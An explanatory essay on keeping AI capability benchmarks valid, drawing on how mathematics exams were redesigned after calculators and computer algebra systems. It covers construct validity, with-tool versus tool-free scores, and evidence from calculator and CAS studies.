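# Keeping AI capability benchmarks meaningful: what exam redesign after calculators and algebra software shows

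## What tests measure, and how calculators and AI tools disturb it

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure what AI models can do and to compare them. Many benchmarks resemble school examinations, and some take their questions directly from them. When calculators reached classrooms, mathematics examiners had to consider that a student with a calculator can answer questions the same student would get wrong on paper, so marks earned with and without one may not mean the same thing. Benchmark scores now raise the same problem, because AI models search the web and run code while they take a test.

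### One question, several ways to answer it

Testers call a single question or task an *item*. A familiar kind of school item is "Find the greatest value of f(x) = x³ − 6x² + 9x + 1 for x between 0 and 5."

A student working with pencil and paper differentiates the function to get 3x² − 12x + 9, factorises that as 3(x − 1)(x − 3), and concludes that the curve is level at x = 1 and x = 3, where f(1) = 5 and f(3) = 1. A student who stops here answers 5, which is wrong because the curve climbs again after x = 3 and f(5) = 21. So the item tests a rule of calculus, some algebra, some arithmetic, and the idea that the greatest value on an interval may be at an endpoint rather than where the slope is zero.

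With a graphing calculator, the student can read the highest point off the curve without differentiating or factorising, but must check that the screen shows the whole curve on the interval. If the screen stops at y = 10, the curve runs off the top before x reaches 5, and the only visible peak is the misleading one at x = 1. A computer algebra system (CAS) is software or a calculator that manipulates symbols, for example solving equations or differentiating exactly. With a CAS, the student types the function and the interval into a maximising command and copies down 21, so the item tests little more than typing.

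*Evolution over Two Decades of CAS-Active Senior Secondary Mathematics Curriculum and Assessment* (Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey, 2022) uses the maximum of a function to illustrate what teachers call an "explosion of methods". A student can build a table of values, trace along a graph, run a built-in app, find where the derivative is zero (by hand or with computer algebra software), or rewrite the function so that its shape reveals the answer. Written as x(x − 3)² + 1, the function clearly keeps increasing after x = 3, so the student only has to compare the hump between 0 and 3 with the endpoint. A student who reasons this way understands much more than one who typed a command, but if both write only "21", the examiner cannot tell them apart.

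### Constructs, and two ways to miss them

A test's *construct* is the ability or quality its designers want to measure. *Construct validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. The cubic may be a sound item for the construct "can carry out the standard calculus procedure" but become useless for it, with no change in wording, once everybody has a CAS.

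In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself. That meaning depends on the items, the people answering them, and the conditions in which they answer, including whether they have a calculator. On his account, we need evidence to judge whether a score keeps its meaning from one setting to another, and the answer always remains open to revision.

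Messick named two threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow to cover important parts of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to the construct. Every test has both problems to some degree. Irrelevant variance can make a test too hard for some people, as when a science test requires so much reading that poor readers fail it however much science they know. It can also make a test too easy, as in Messick's example of a reading passage or a piece of sight-reading music that some candidates already know.

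Tools can introduce both irrelevant easiness and irrelevant difficulty. If the construct is calculus by hand, a CAS that answers the cubic outright is a source of irrelevant easiness. A CAS can also add irrelevant difficulty. Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey note that examiners in the Australian state of Victoria, where students take one mathematics paper with CAS, regularly report that students miscopy the machine's output into their written answers.

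Banning the tool can also distort what an exam measures. Before CAS, Victoria's examiners had to set fairly simple functions with well-behaved coefficients so that students could finish the working by hand in time. The cubic above is an example, with coefficients chosen so that its derivative factorises. A paper full of these items leaves out most of the functions that an engineer would meet, so the absence of a tool causes underrepresentation.

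People often disagree about where the construct ends. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, yet the American curriculum standards of 1989 made both part of a broader ability, "mathematical power". He also noted that if a test is meant only to predict performance in a later task, and that task needs reading as well as subject knowledge, then the test's reading demands are relevant. Much of the later argument about tools follows the same reasoning, with skill in using a calculator or a search engine in place of reading.

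The *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), the main professional guidance in the United States, take the same view. Written jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), they tie validity to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and reject the bare phrase "the validity of the test". Evidence that a mathematics test places students in suitable courses does not justify a school in using the same scores to judge its teachers. The 2014 text is being revised, and NCME's *President's Message* (2026) reported that the new draft was on track for public comment in early autumn.

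### What each technology took over

The state of Victoria has allowed scientific calculators in its examinations since 1978, when they replaced slide rules and tables of logarithms. They took over arithmetic and looking up values. Graphing calculators, allowed since 1997, could also produce curves and tables. Since 2010, examiners in the calculus subjects have assumed that every student has a computer algebra system (CAS), which does much of the routine algebra and calculus and gives exact symbolic answers where a graph gives approximate ones. An AI model accepts the question as worded on the page and returns a worked solution.

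AI models differ in kind from calculators and computer algebra systems (CAS). In Victoria, longer answers earn marks for formulating a problem, computing the result and interpreting it. Calculators and CAS took over the computing. A student with the best CAS still had to turn a paragraph about a water tank into a function, and still had to notice if the answer was impossible, such as a negative volume. An AI model can do the formulating and interpreting as well. The calculator precedent is therefore weakest as a guide to AI where the model can do the whole item.

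### Benchmarks, models and harnesses

The vocabulary carries over with little change when the test-taker is an AI model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon", its word for what testers call the construct. In GSM8K, a well-known early benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

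Both of Messick's threats also apply to AI benchmarks. If a benchmark requires an awkward output format, a model can lose marks for the format even when its reasoning was sound. If a benchmark borrows problems from a calculator-free contest such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it also inherits numbers that are easy to work with by hand, like those in the hand-picked cubic. Bean and colleagues point out that success on these problems would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

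People often use the following four terms loosely. The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text (and often images) and produces text. A *tool* is anything outside the test-taker that does part of the work, such as a calculator, a computer algebra system (CAS), a code interpreter, a search engine or, for a person, an AI model. The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits during a test. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness runs the search or code and adds the result to the text the model reads next. An *agent* is a model and harness that repeat this cycle many times, with the model choosing each step based on the last result.

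A model without tools has to work through the cubic in its own text, much as a student does on paper. With a code interpreter, it can write a few lines that call a CAS and then report the output. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but the interpreter changes the chance of an algebra mistake. If the harness also offers a search engine, that changes which facts the model can use.

Developers often publish scores both with and without tools. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions across many academic subjects. Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released in September 2026, scored 60.9% on it without tools and 65.0% with them. These scores are from the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), as the software company Vellum reproduces it.

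Tools help some models more than others, so one cannot simply add the 4.1-point gap to any model's score. In the same table, Claude Opus 5 gains 7.0 points from tools, which cuts Fable 5.1's lead over it from 4.3 points to 1.4. Figures that R&D World (2026) collected from developers in June show a wider spread. With tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 41.4% to 52.2%, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5%. Presumably a model gains nothing from using tools to look up an answer it can already give without them. But each company ran its own tests with its own tools, which may account for some of the difference.

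Vellum treats the gap between models' scores without tools as the informative one, calling it "raw reasoning with no crutch". That is right for a reader who wants to know what the network can do alone. Someone choosing a system for daily use, with search switched on, learns more from the scores with tools, which are nearly equal.

"With tools" is also a vague label. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web digest of Anthropic's test set-up, lists what it meant for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview: web search, page fetching, code execution, calls to tools from within programs, and a routine that condensed the model's working notes every 50,000 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text), up to a total of three million. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Because all of these things changed together, the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from the search engine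 and how much from the extra room to work. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for answers taken from such sites, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Without those precautions, part of the gain could have been irrelevant easiness from copied answers.

Harnesses can affect scores even when the kind of tool stays the same. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information online, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents working together, according to R&D World. Similarly, two students with the same make of calculator may not have the same tool. One of the teachers in Victoria whom Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey consulted described students who bring files of ready-made templates for standard questions into the examination on their calculators.

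Sometimes it is even unclear which system a score measures. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that make it refuse certain questions, and a harness can pass those questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Scores that include Opus 4.8's answers measure the combination of both models and the rule for switching between them.

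### What a higher score can mean

Suppose that a developer's with-tools score on some benchmark rises by nine points in two months. Something close to this happened in autumn 2026: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Fable 5.1's successor, lists the new model at 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and the old one at 65.6%. The page has no tool-free score for either. (Its figure for Fable 5.1 is also slightly above the 65.0% in September's table, a reminder that even one model under one label need not have one score.)

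A rise in the with-tools score does not show what caused it. The new model may know more and reason better, and that may well explain most of the rise. But the score could also rise because of a better search engine, a longer time limit or a cleverer harness, with little change in the model itself. Or worked answers may have spread across the web, so that questions that once required expertise now require a good search query.

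The right response to a higher score depends on why it rose. If ability has grown, the benchmark is working as intended. If the tool has improved, the score is still informative, but it describes the whole system, and anyone who quotes it should name the tool. If an item no longer tests the ability it was written to test, it needs replacing. A calculus examiner whose students suddenly all find the maximum of a cubic faces the same choice, and can't tell from the marks alone which response is right.

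Tools don't always raise scores. Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey describe a recent examination question with simultaneous equations that students could solve easily by substitution. Many used CAS instead, which sometimes took a very long time, and some devices produced no output. Their marks understated their algebra skills but fairly reflected their judgement about when to use a machine. Whether that judgement should count towards the score again depends on the construct the exam is meant to measure.

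Two kinds of evidence in Messick's account are directly relevant to the problem. One comes from changing the test conditions and checking whether scores change as the theory of the construct predicts. A simple example is running a test with and without tools. The other comes from studying how people reach their answers, either by asking them or by having them think aloud as they work. Both take more work than marking a list of final answers, which is all that an exact-match metric requires.

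## What happened to students' skills when calculators and algebra software came in

Education researchers began comparing tests with and without calculators soon after the machines reached classrooms. They worried mainly that students who learned with calculators would be unable to calculate without them. In a typical early study, some classes used calculators in mathematics lessons and others did not, and researchers tested all the students before and after. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review of 34 studies, reported that calculators helped students compute, especially if students could also use them on the final test. There was little evidence that calculators helped students understand concepts. Later, larger reviews estimated how much results depended on whether students could use calculators during the test.

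### Two meta-analyses of calculator use

The studies used different tests with different totals, so averaging their raw marks makes little sense. Researchers convert each result into an *effect size*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose students who learned with calculators average 54 on a test, students who learned without them average 52, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a student in the middle of the calculator group would beat about 58% of the other group. An effect size of zero means that the two groups had the same average, and a negative effect size means that the calculator group did worse.

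Most of the evidence on calculators comes from two *meta-analyses*, which average the effect sizes from many studies. Both began as dissertations supervised by Donald Dessart at the University of Tennessee. Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984) covers 529 effect sizes from 79 research reports, and Hembree and Dessart published the results as a journal paper in 1986. Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) updates that work with 53 studies from 1984 onwards, and her 2003 journal version covers 54.

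Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) compared the two meta-analyses in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, written for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity. The table gives their main figures, with the number of studies for each in brackets. Positive numbers favour students who used calculators in lessons.

| What the test measured | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
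|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculators in the test | 0.137 (57) | −0.02 (14) |
| Calculation, calculators in the test | 0.636 (29) | 0.32 (19) |
| Problem solving | 0.203 (33) | 0.22 (12) |
| Attitudes to mathematics | 0.190 (56) | 0.20 (12) |

When the test did not allow calculators, the two groups scored nearly the same. If scores follow a bell curve, the middle student in the calculator group would beat 55% of the other group by Hembree and Dessart's figure and 49% by Ellington's. When the test allowed calculators, that student would beat 74% and 63%, respectively. The measured effect of calculators on calculation therefore depends on whether students could use them during the test.

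The row for tests without calculators shows what students can do on their own after learning with a calculator. The row for tests with calculators also includes the help the calculator gives during the test, such as preventing slips in long division. Presumably a good part of the larger effect comes from that help rather than from anything the students learned.

One comparison in the table mixes two measures. Ellington's −0.02 is for computation alone, while her 0.32 is for "operational skills", which also include concepts. Hodgen and colleagues list enough of her other results to compare like with like. All three effects are higher when the test allows calculators, though the increase varies a good deal: computation rises from −0.02 to 0.41, concepts from −0.05 to 0.44, and operational skills overall from 0.17 to 0.32. Neither overall figure lies between the figures for computation and concepts,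 probably because different studies reported different measures.

Hembree and Dessart's problem-solving effect of 0.203 comes from tests taken without calculators, in grades other than 4 and 7. Their other problem-solving effects ranged from 0.005 to 0.458, and those from tests with calculators were higher. Ellington's dissertation also found that students in all grades solved problems better after learning with calculators, even when they were tested without them. These results are the best evidence that calculators improved a skill students kept without them, though an effect of about 0.2 is small. Ellington suggested that the gain may be greatest where teachers use curriculum materials written for use with calculators.

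The two reviews differ a little on weaker students. Ellington found that in tests without calculators, low-ability students in all grades and average students in high school gained. High-ability students and average students in younger grades neither gained nor lost. Hembree and Dessart found an effect of −0.107 for low attainers across 13 studies, too small to distinguish from chance. Hodgen and colleagues rate Ellington's methods more highly and give her results more weight, partly because calculators and students' familiarity with them had changed so much since the 1970s.

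### Younger children and the way they were taught

Hembree and Dessart found that calculators seemed to harm one group, children in Grade 4, who are nine or ten years old. Seven studies of that grade showed a statistically significant average effect of −0.152 on calculation without calculators. In his dissertation, Hembree wrote that sustained calculator use in Grade 4 "appears to damage students' basic skills".

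This is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from only seven studies, and a researcher who checks many grades separately will sometimes find a bad result by chance. But international test data raise the same concern about the same age. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) tests children in many countries at two ages, which correspond to Years 5 and 9 in England (Year 5 is the American Grade 4). In a 2012 analysis of the 2007 results, Jeremy Hodgen compared countries by their calculator policies. Year 5 children scored significantly lower in countries that left calculator use unrestricted than in countries that restricted or banned it. In Year 9, however, students scored higher where use was unrestricted than where it was banned.

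These are correlations between countries, and nobody assigned the policies at random. A country that lets nine-year-olds use calculators freely may also spend less time on written arithmetic, or may differ in wealth or in how it trains teachers. Governments may also change their calculator rules in response to poor results. It seems safer not to take the Year 5 pattern as proof that calculators harm students, or the Year 9 pattern as proof that they help. At most, the TIMSS pattern and the Grade 4 studies make calculators look riskier for children who are still learning arithmetic than for older students.

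How often children use calculators may matter too. Hodgen and colleagues cite the Leverhulme Numeracy Research Programme, a five-year English study of primary-school children, in which attainment tended to be lower both where children rarely had access to calculators and where they had access on most days. This is again a correlation, but it would be hard to explain if calculators were simply good or bad for arithmetic.

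The Calculator-Aware Number project (CAN), a large research and development project in English primary schools, is the strongest evidence that teaching determines the outcome. Teachers encouraged children to invent their own methods of mental calculation from an early age, and explicitly taught them to break numbers apart, so that a child might add 47 and 36 by adding 40 and 30, then 7 and 6. They also expected children to decide responsibly when to use a calculator. The project's leaders, who reported on it in 1991, warned that a calculator-aware curriculum was much more than an ordinary one with calculators "bolted on".

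In a follow-up published in 1998, Ken Ruthven compared pupils who had calculators throughout primary school under this approach with a control group from other schools. The project pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent in it. They also used calculators less often than the control group, and mental methods more often. In the other schools, daily rounds of "quickfire calculation" had taught children that mental arithmetic was something to do fast or abandon. Lessons there concentrated on approved written methods, and pupils had little practice in deciding for themselves when to use a calculator.

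We can't tell from Ruthven's comparison how much the calculators contributed, because the project also changed how mental arithmetic was taught. The same lessons might have worked as well without calculators. But the comparison is a counterexample to the idea that early access to a calculator must ruin mental arithmetic. It may also help to explain the Grade 4 result. The Grade 4 studies that Hembree reviewed mostly combined calculators with traditional instruction, which is close to the "bolted on" version that the project's leaders had warned against. Nobody in these sources tested that explanation directly.

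### Algebra software in Victoria

Most teenagers have already learned the arithmetic that a basic calculator does for them, but they are still learning the algebra and calculus that a computer algebra system (CAS) does in their upper-secondary courses. The worry about lost skills is therefore stronger for CAS than for basic calculators.

Victoria offered an unusual chance to compare the by-hand skills of students who had learned with different tools. From 2006 to 2009, schools there could choose between two equivalent versions of the main course in functions, algebra, calculus and probability. Students used a graphing calculator in Mathematical Methods and a computer algebra system (CAS) in Mathematical Methods (CAS). At the end of Year 12, both groups sat an identical one-hour paper without technology, which examiners had designed to assess concepts and standard methods by hand. Each group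 then took a two-hour paper with its own tool. The comparison is therefore between students who used CAS and students who used graphing calculators, and it includes no students who learned without technology.

Norton, Leigh-Lancaster and colleagues, in *Mathematical Methods and Mathematical Methods Computer Algebra System (CAS) 2006*, analysed the first year. On the tool-free paper, 538 students from the CAS course averaged 21.22 marks out of 40, and 16,057 from the other course averaged 21.12. Each group did better on 11 of the 22 question parts.

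The two-hour papers shared many questions, and the CAS students did better on these. They averaged 12.13 on the 17 shared multiple-choice questions, against 11.50 for the other students, and 21.99 marks on 22 shared parts of longer questions, against 19.91. In the same exam season, then, the CAS students scored about the same as the others without their tools but higher with them, much as in the calculator studies.

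Not all of that lead came from the CAS. One multiple-choice question asked for the values of k that satisfy |2k + 1| = k + 1. A CAS gives both solutions, 0 and −2/3, with one typed command. A graphing calculator's equation solver finds one at a time, so a student might stop after the first. The CAS group did better on this question by 19 percentage points. It also did better by 15 points on a question about where a logarithm involving an absolute value is defined, although neither tool answers that question directly. The absolute value function had been in the CAS course for four years but was new to the other course.

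Differences between the courses could also work against the CAS students. They did markedly worse on two linked parts of a probability question. Norton and colleagues think this is because the CAS course also taught conditional probability with matrices, which made these parts harder than they were with the tree diagrams the other students knew. Schools usually change the syllabus when they adopt a new tool, so differences in exam marks reflect both changes.

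The 2007 results looked even better for CAS. *The 2007 Common Technology Free Examination for Victorian Certificate of Education* (Leigh-Lancaster, Norton and colleagues, 2008) covers nearly three times as many CAS students. On a harder tool-free exam, 13,705 students from the course without CAS averaged 16.9 marks out of 40, and 1,528 from the CAS course averaged 18.6. The standard deviation was 11.9 in both groups, so the 1.7-mark gap is an effect size of about 0.14. The gap is small, but with this many students it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The CAS group's average was equal or higher on all 18 exam items.

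Schools had chosen which course to teach, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the CAS group's lead in the exam doesn't by itself show that learning with CAS improved students' algebra by hand. In June 2007, before the exams, students had taken the state's General Achievement Test. On its mathematics part, the CAS group averaged 25.1 out of 35 and the others 24.4, with a standard deviation of about 6. This lead of roughly 0.12 standard deviations is nearly as large as the lead in the exam. If both tests measured the same ability, CAS could account for about 0.3 of a mark out of 40 in the exam.

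That subtraction is rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. By June, most of the CAS students had presumably been on their course for over a year, so CAS may have helped produce their lead on the general test, in which case subtracting that lead removes part of what we want to measure. In a third comparison, Victoria's tertiary admissions body, which compares students' results across all their subjects, put the two groups almost level, at 35.84 and 35.73 on a scale from 0 to 50. It is also unclear which group the schools' choices favoured. High-achieving schools tended to stay with the older course, where their students already did well, but low-achieving schools may have been cautious about switching too. Leigh-Lancaster and colleagues accept that their CAS group could have been slightly abler on average. The safest reading is that CAS students did about as well by hand as similar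 students without CAS, and there is no good evidence that they did better.

Leigh-Lancaster and colleagues also looked for *differential item functioning* (DIF), which occurs when two groups of equal overall ability do differently on a particular item. Total scores can hide such differences. If CAS students had forgotten how to factorise but had become better at reading graphs, their totals might match the other group's even though they did clearly worse on the factorising items. A test for DIF compares students with the same total score to see whether those from one course do better on a given item. The researchers did this with a statistical model of how the chance of success on each item rises with ability.

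They found very little DIF, with marginal differences on three of the 18 items. Among stronger students, the CAS group did slightly worse on one of the three and slightly better on the other two. Weaker CAS students also did better on one of them. So CAS does not seem to have caused a specific weakness in any of the by-hand skills tested.

However, DIF analysis compares students with the same total score on the same test, so it cannot detect a gain or loss that affects all items equally. If CAS had made every student slightly worse at everything, the totals would have dropped but the item-by-item comparison would have looked the same. Only average scores could reveal such a change, but they may also reflect which schools chose CAS.

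Both courses also required the same skills by hand, and everyone knew that students would sit a tool-free paper, so teachers had good reason to make them practise. Leigh-Lancaster and colleagues credit these shared requirements for the similar results. Victoria's experience therefore supports the claim that students can learn with CAS and keep their algebra skills if the course and the exam still require them. We can infer little from it about a school system that brings in CAS and drops the tool-free paper.

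In Denmark, where CAS also became part of school mathematics, Uffe Thomas Jankvist and Morten Misfeldt argued in 2015 that CAS can itself cause difficulties in learning mathematics. Victoria's averages don't rule this out, because a tool that helped some students and held back others could leave the average unchanged. But that would probably have spread the marks out more, and the standard deviations of the two groups in 2007 were almost identical. This is some evidence against large opposing effects, though it can't show what happened to any individual student. A teacher still has a problem if a student presses "solve" instead of learning to rearrange an equation, even if the state average doesn't change.

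### Small effects, and fewer of them in strict studies

Reviews of computer algebra systems (CAS) and other classroom software outside Victoria have mostly found modest benefits. *Evidence for Benefit?* (Drijvers, 2016) cites a 2008 meta-analysis by Tokpah in which 102 effect sizes for CAS averaged 0.38, a weak to medium effect. That single average doesn't show how much of the effect comes from tests in which students could use the CAS, a question that also matters for calculators.

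For digital tools in general, the average effects are lower. Li and Ma (2010) found an average of 0.28 across 46 studies, Rakes and colleagues (2010) found between 0.15 and 0.17 for technology in algebra, and Cheung and Slavin (2013) found 0.16. Li and Ma gave more weight to studies with more students. When they weighted every effect size equally, the average was 0.71, because small studies with very large effects pulled it up. Cheung and Slavin also found smaller effects in large studies than in small ones, and in randomised experiments than in studies that compared existing groups. The effects did not grow over the years, even as the software improved.

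Drijvers cautions that almost any new teaching method has a positive effect when researchers try it out, perhaps because teachers and pupils put more effort into something new. An effect of 0.2 is therefore small. The same caution applies to the calculator studies. He also notes that hardly anyone repeats earlier studies to check their results.

Drijvers and four colleagues ran a stricter trial themselves, with online algebra exercises for 13- and 14-year-olds. Each teacher taught two parallel classes, and the researchers randomly chose one to use the software. They tested 842 students on paper before, during and after the course, and twice more later. The software group started slightly behind by chance, never caught up, and had fallen significantly further behind by the last test. The same software had previously worked well with older students, and teachers had reported success with it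 in lower grades.

The researchers suggested several possible reasons. Teachers may have carried ideas from the software into their ordinary classes, which would have narrowed any difference. The online tasks may have prepared students poorly for more complex problems, or the on-screen feedback may have been inadequate. Students may also have had trouble applying on paper what they did on screen, a long-standing concern about calculators. The exercise software was not a CAS, so the result is not direct evidence about one. It still gives reason not to assume that a tool that helps in one setting will help in another, and the delayed tests make it more informative than most of the calculator research.

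### How far the findings reach

Most of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis tested students immediately after the lessons. Too few tested them again later to show whether the effects lasted, and her dissertation found too little data to judge whether skills carried over to other subjects. The lack of later tests is a serious gap because people who worry about calculators mostly worry about long-term effects. A student who can still do long division a week after the experiment may not be able to do it three years later. The results for Ruthven's pupils, who had used calculators throughout primary school, are reassuring, but their teaching was also unusual.

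The two meta-analyses also cover old devices, in research from 1969 to 2002 that came mostly or entirely from the United States. Twenty-two of Ellington's 54 studies concerned graphing calculators, which had larger effects when students could use them in the test, though the effects varied a lot. Neither review separated basic from scientific calculators. No study in either review involved a tool that could read a word problem and return a worked answer, so we cannot tell from them whether a student who learns with an AI model keeps the skills that students with calculators kept.

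The tests without calculators are also of limited use for AI benchmarks because they measure how people's skills changed over months or years of learning with a machine. An ordinary benchmark run does not change a model's weights, so using a code interpreter during the run does not weaken the model's ability to work without one. Something like lost skill might still arise during training, if a developer always gave a model a code interpreter and it never learned to calculate reliably in its own text. Testing for this would require comparing models with different training, as Hembree and Ellington compared students from different classrooms.

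The tests that allowed calculators are more like benchmarks that allow tools. Evaluators can give one model the same questions with and without the tool, whereas the education researchers had to compare different groups of children and hope the groups were alike.

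## Deciding whether the tool is part of the ability

Running a model with and without a tool produces two scores, but doesn't establish which one measures the ability in question. The designer has to decide that before writing any items. If the test is meant to measure what the test-taker can do alone, the tool makes it easier for reasons unrelated to that ability. If it is meant to measure what the test-taker and the tool can do together, a test without the tool is too narrow.

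### Alone or together

Educational psychologists faced this choice when computers reached classrooms. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person is using it, from effects *of* it, which are changes that stay with the person afterwards, away from the machine. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example that playing the piano more rhythmically while a metronome ticks is different from having acquired a better sense of rhythm.

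In the calculator research, tests that banned calculators measured the effects of learning with them, and tests that allowed calculators measured those effects plus the help they gave during the test. Salomon and colleagues asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the "joint system" of person and machine. They described one view that emphasises how well the two perform together, and another that emphasises what the person retains from working with the machine.

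In *Person-plus*, David Perkins (1993) argues for assessing the "person-plus", meaning a person together with the notes, instruments and colleagues around them, rather than the "person-solo". An engineer designing a bridge works with tables of material strengths, building regulations and design software, and nobody would judge the engineer's competence without them. Perkins asks why it should matter whether an idea is in a student's head or in a well-organised notebook, if the student can find it quickly. He complains that schools let students study with books and encyclopedias and then test them with little more than pencil and paper.

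He also argues that using a tool well is a skill in itself. Many people assume a "fingertip effect", his term for the idea that anyone given a tool will automatically use it well. In the research he cites, students with word processors mostly corrected spelling and small points of style, while experienced writers used them to restructure whole texts. An exam without word processors would not measure this difference.

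However, Perkins makes an exception for what he calls higher-order knowledge: how to approach a problem in a subject, what counts as a justification, and how to run an inquiry. He thinks people should carry this knowledge in their heads because they need it from moment to moment and in many places. It is also compact and changes slowly, so there is little to gain from storing it elsewhere. As a rough principle, then, a designer should test the knowledge that directs the tool with the tool taken away, and worry less about the operations the tool carries out. Salomon (1993), in *Salomon on Distributed Cognition*, wanted schools to develop both the ability to hand tasks to technology and abilities that don't depend on it.

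### Sorting school algebra

An examiner can't tell from general principles whether to ask students to factorise x² − x − 6 by hand. In 2000, four German and Austrian mathematics educators, Herget, Heugl and two colleagues, published the results of a two-day discussion of such questions in *Indispensable Manual Calculation Skills in a CAS-Environment*. They imagined an exam in two parts, the first without even a simple calculator and the second with any technology the student liked. They then sorted questions into three "pots": those they would ask in the first part, those they would leave to the machine, and those they could not agree on or place.

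The distinctions between what students had to do by hand and what they could leave to a machine were fine. They had to factorise x² − 4 by hand but could use a machine for x² − x − 6, while x² + 4x + 4 was disputed. They had to estimate √80 themselves but could use a machine to get its digits. They had to solve 5x − 6 = 15 by hand, but not 5x − 6 = 2x + 15. In calculus, they had to differentiate sin x by hand but could use a machine for x sin x.

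Most of these choices followed the rule that students should do a single elementary step themselves and could delegate a chain of such steps. Factorising 15 takes one step and factorising 30 takes two. But Herget and colleagues also kept some skills because students need them to supervise the machine. A student who can factorise x² − 4 has practised deciding whether factorising will help, which they need to do to use a calculator's "factor" command sensibly. They kept the equation ax = 5 because the algebra software of the time did not treat a = 0 separately. The equation has no solution in that case, so the answer x = 5/a fails. A better program would remove that reason, so a list like this one needs revising as tools improve.

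Their most radical proposal was to drop the quadratic formula from the list of indispensable manual skills. They still wanted teachers to explain it, and they expected students to practise harder examples by hand than the exam would contain. They did not want to move the questions delegated to technology into the part of the exam that allowed it, because a question like "multiply 3.2987 by 4.1298" on its own tests little more than whether a student can operate a calculator.

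The disputed pot reflects a disagreement about how students learn. Some of the four thought that students need to work with expressions like x² + 4x + 4 to recognise algebraic structure at all. But Austrian classroom projects had produced some evidence that students who used algebra software could learn to choose a strategy without learning to carry it out by hand. The first view has some support among teachers. *Computer algebra systems permitted but are they used* cites a survey by Pierce and Ball (2009) in which almost a quarter of 92 respondents agreed that students "don't understand maths unless they do it by hand first".

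French researchers developed this into a more careful objection. In *Instrumenting Mathematical Activity*, Ruthven reports Michèle Artigue's argument that a technique is valuable both because it produces answers and because it helps a student understand the objects it works on. A student who delegates the technique to a tool still gets the answers but may lose some of the understanding. Artigue studied one student, Frederic, who had to describe an unfamiliar function whose graph has two separate branches. One branch lay far outside the calculator's standard window, so he graphed only the other, which looked like the cubic curves he already knew.

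Jean-Baptiste Lagrange made the same objection to a well-known American experiment. In 1988 Kathleen Heid reported on a calculus course in which computers did most of the routine procedures for twelve weeks, and students practised them by hand only in the last three. Lagrange accepted that routine practice could wait, but denied that anyone can teach concepts directly, without techniques. In Ruthven's reading, the experiment replaced one set of techniques with a less formal one. If he is right, a designer who removes a manual skill from the construct should ask what students will do in its place, and whether that needs testing too. The results from Victoria don't settle the matter, because students there still had to practise algebra by hand for a paper without technology.

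Peschek and Schneider, two Austrian researchers at Klagenfurt, prefer a simpler criterion. In *How to Identify Basic Knowledge and Basic Skills?*, they divide mathematics into representing a situation in symbols, operating on the symbols by rules, and interpreting the result. They would leave most of the operating to machines, because most adults will never be mathematicians but will often have to question experts and judge their answers, which calls for representing and interpreting. One of their sample questions is at what income a person should prefer a 2% pay rise to a rise of €50. The answer is anything above €2,500, and they don't much mind whether a student uses a machine to calculate it.

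Both criteria depend on the machine only carrying out operations, so neither works for AI models. But the method Herget and colleagues used can still be applied, which was to go through the skills one at a time, give reasons for many of the choices, and publish the cases they could not settle. Pinkernell, in *Mathematisches Grundwissen und digitale Werkzeuge*, cites their work as an example of attempts to separate the skills students need without aids from those they may use tools for. However, he thinks that what students should know at the end of school, with or without aids, depends on the circumstances.

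### What benchmark designers say they measure

Few AI benchmarks come with anything as explicit as the three pots. Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark designers define and defend their constructs. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model cut them to 522. Experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

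Twenty-nine reviewers coded the papers on 21 questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and metric it used, and what its designers claimed based on the results. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. About 53% of the papers offered evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

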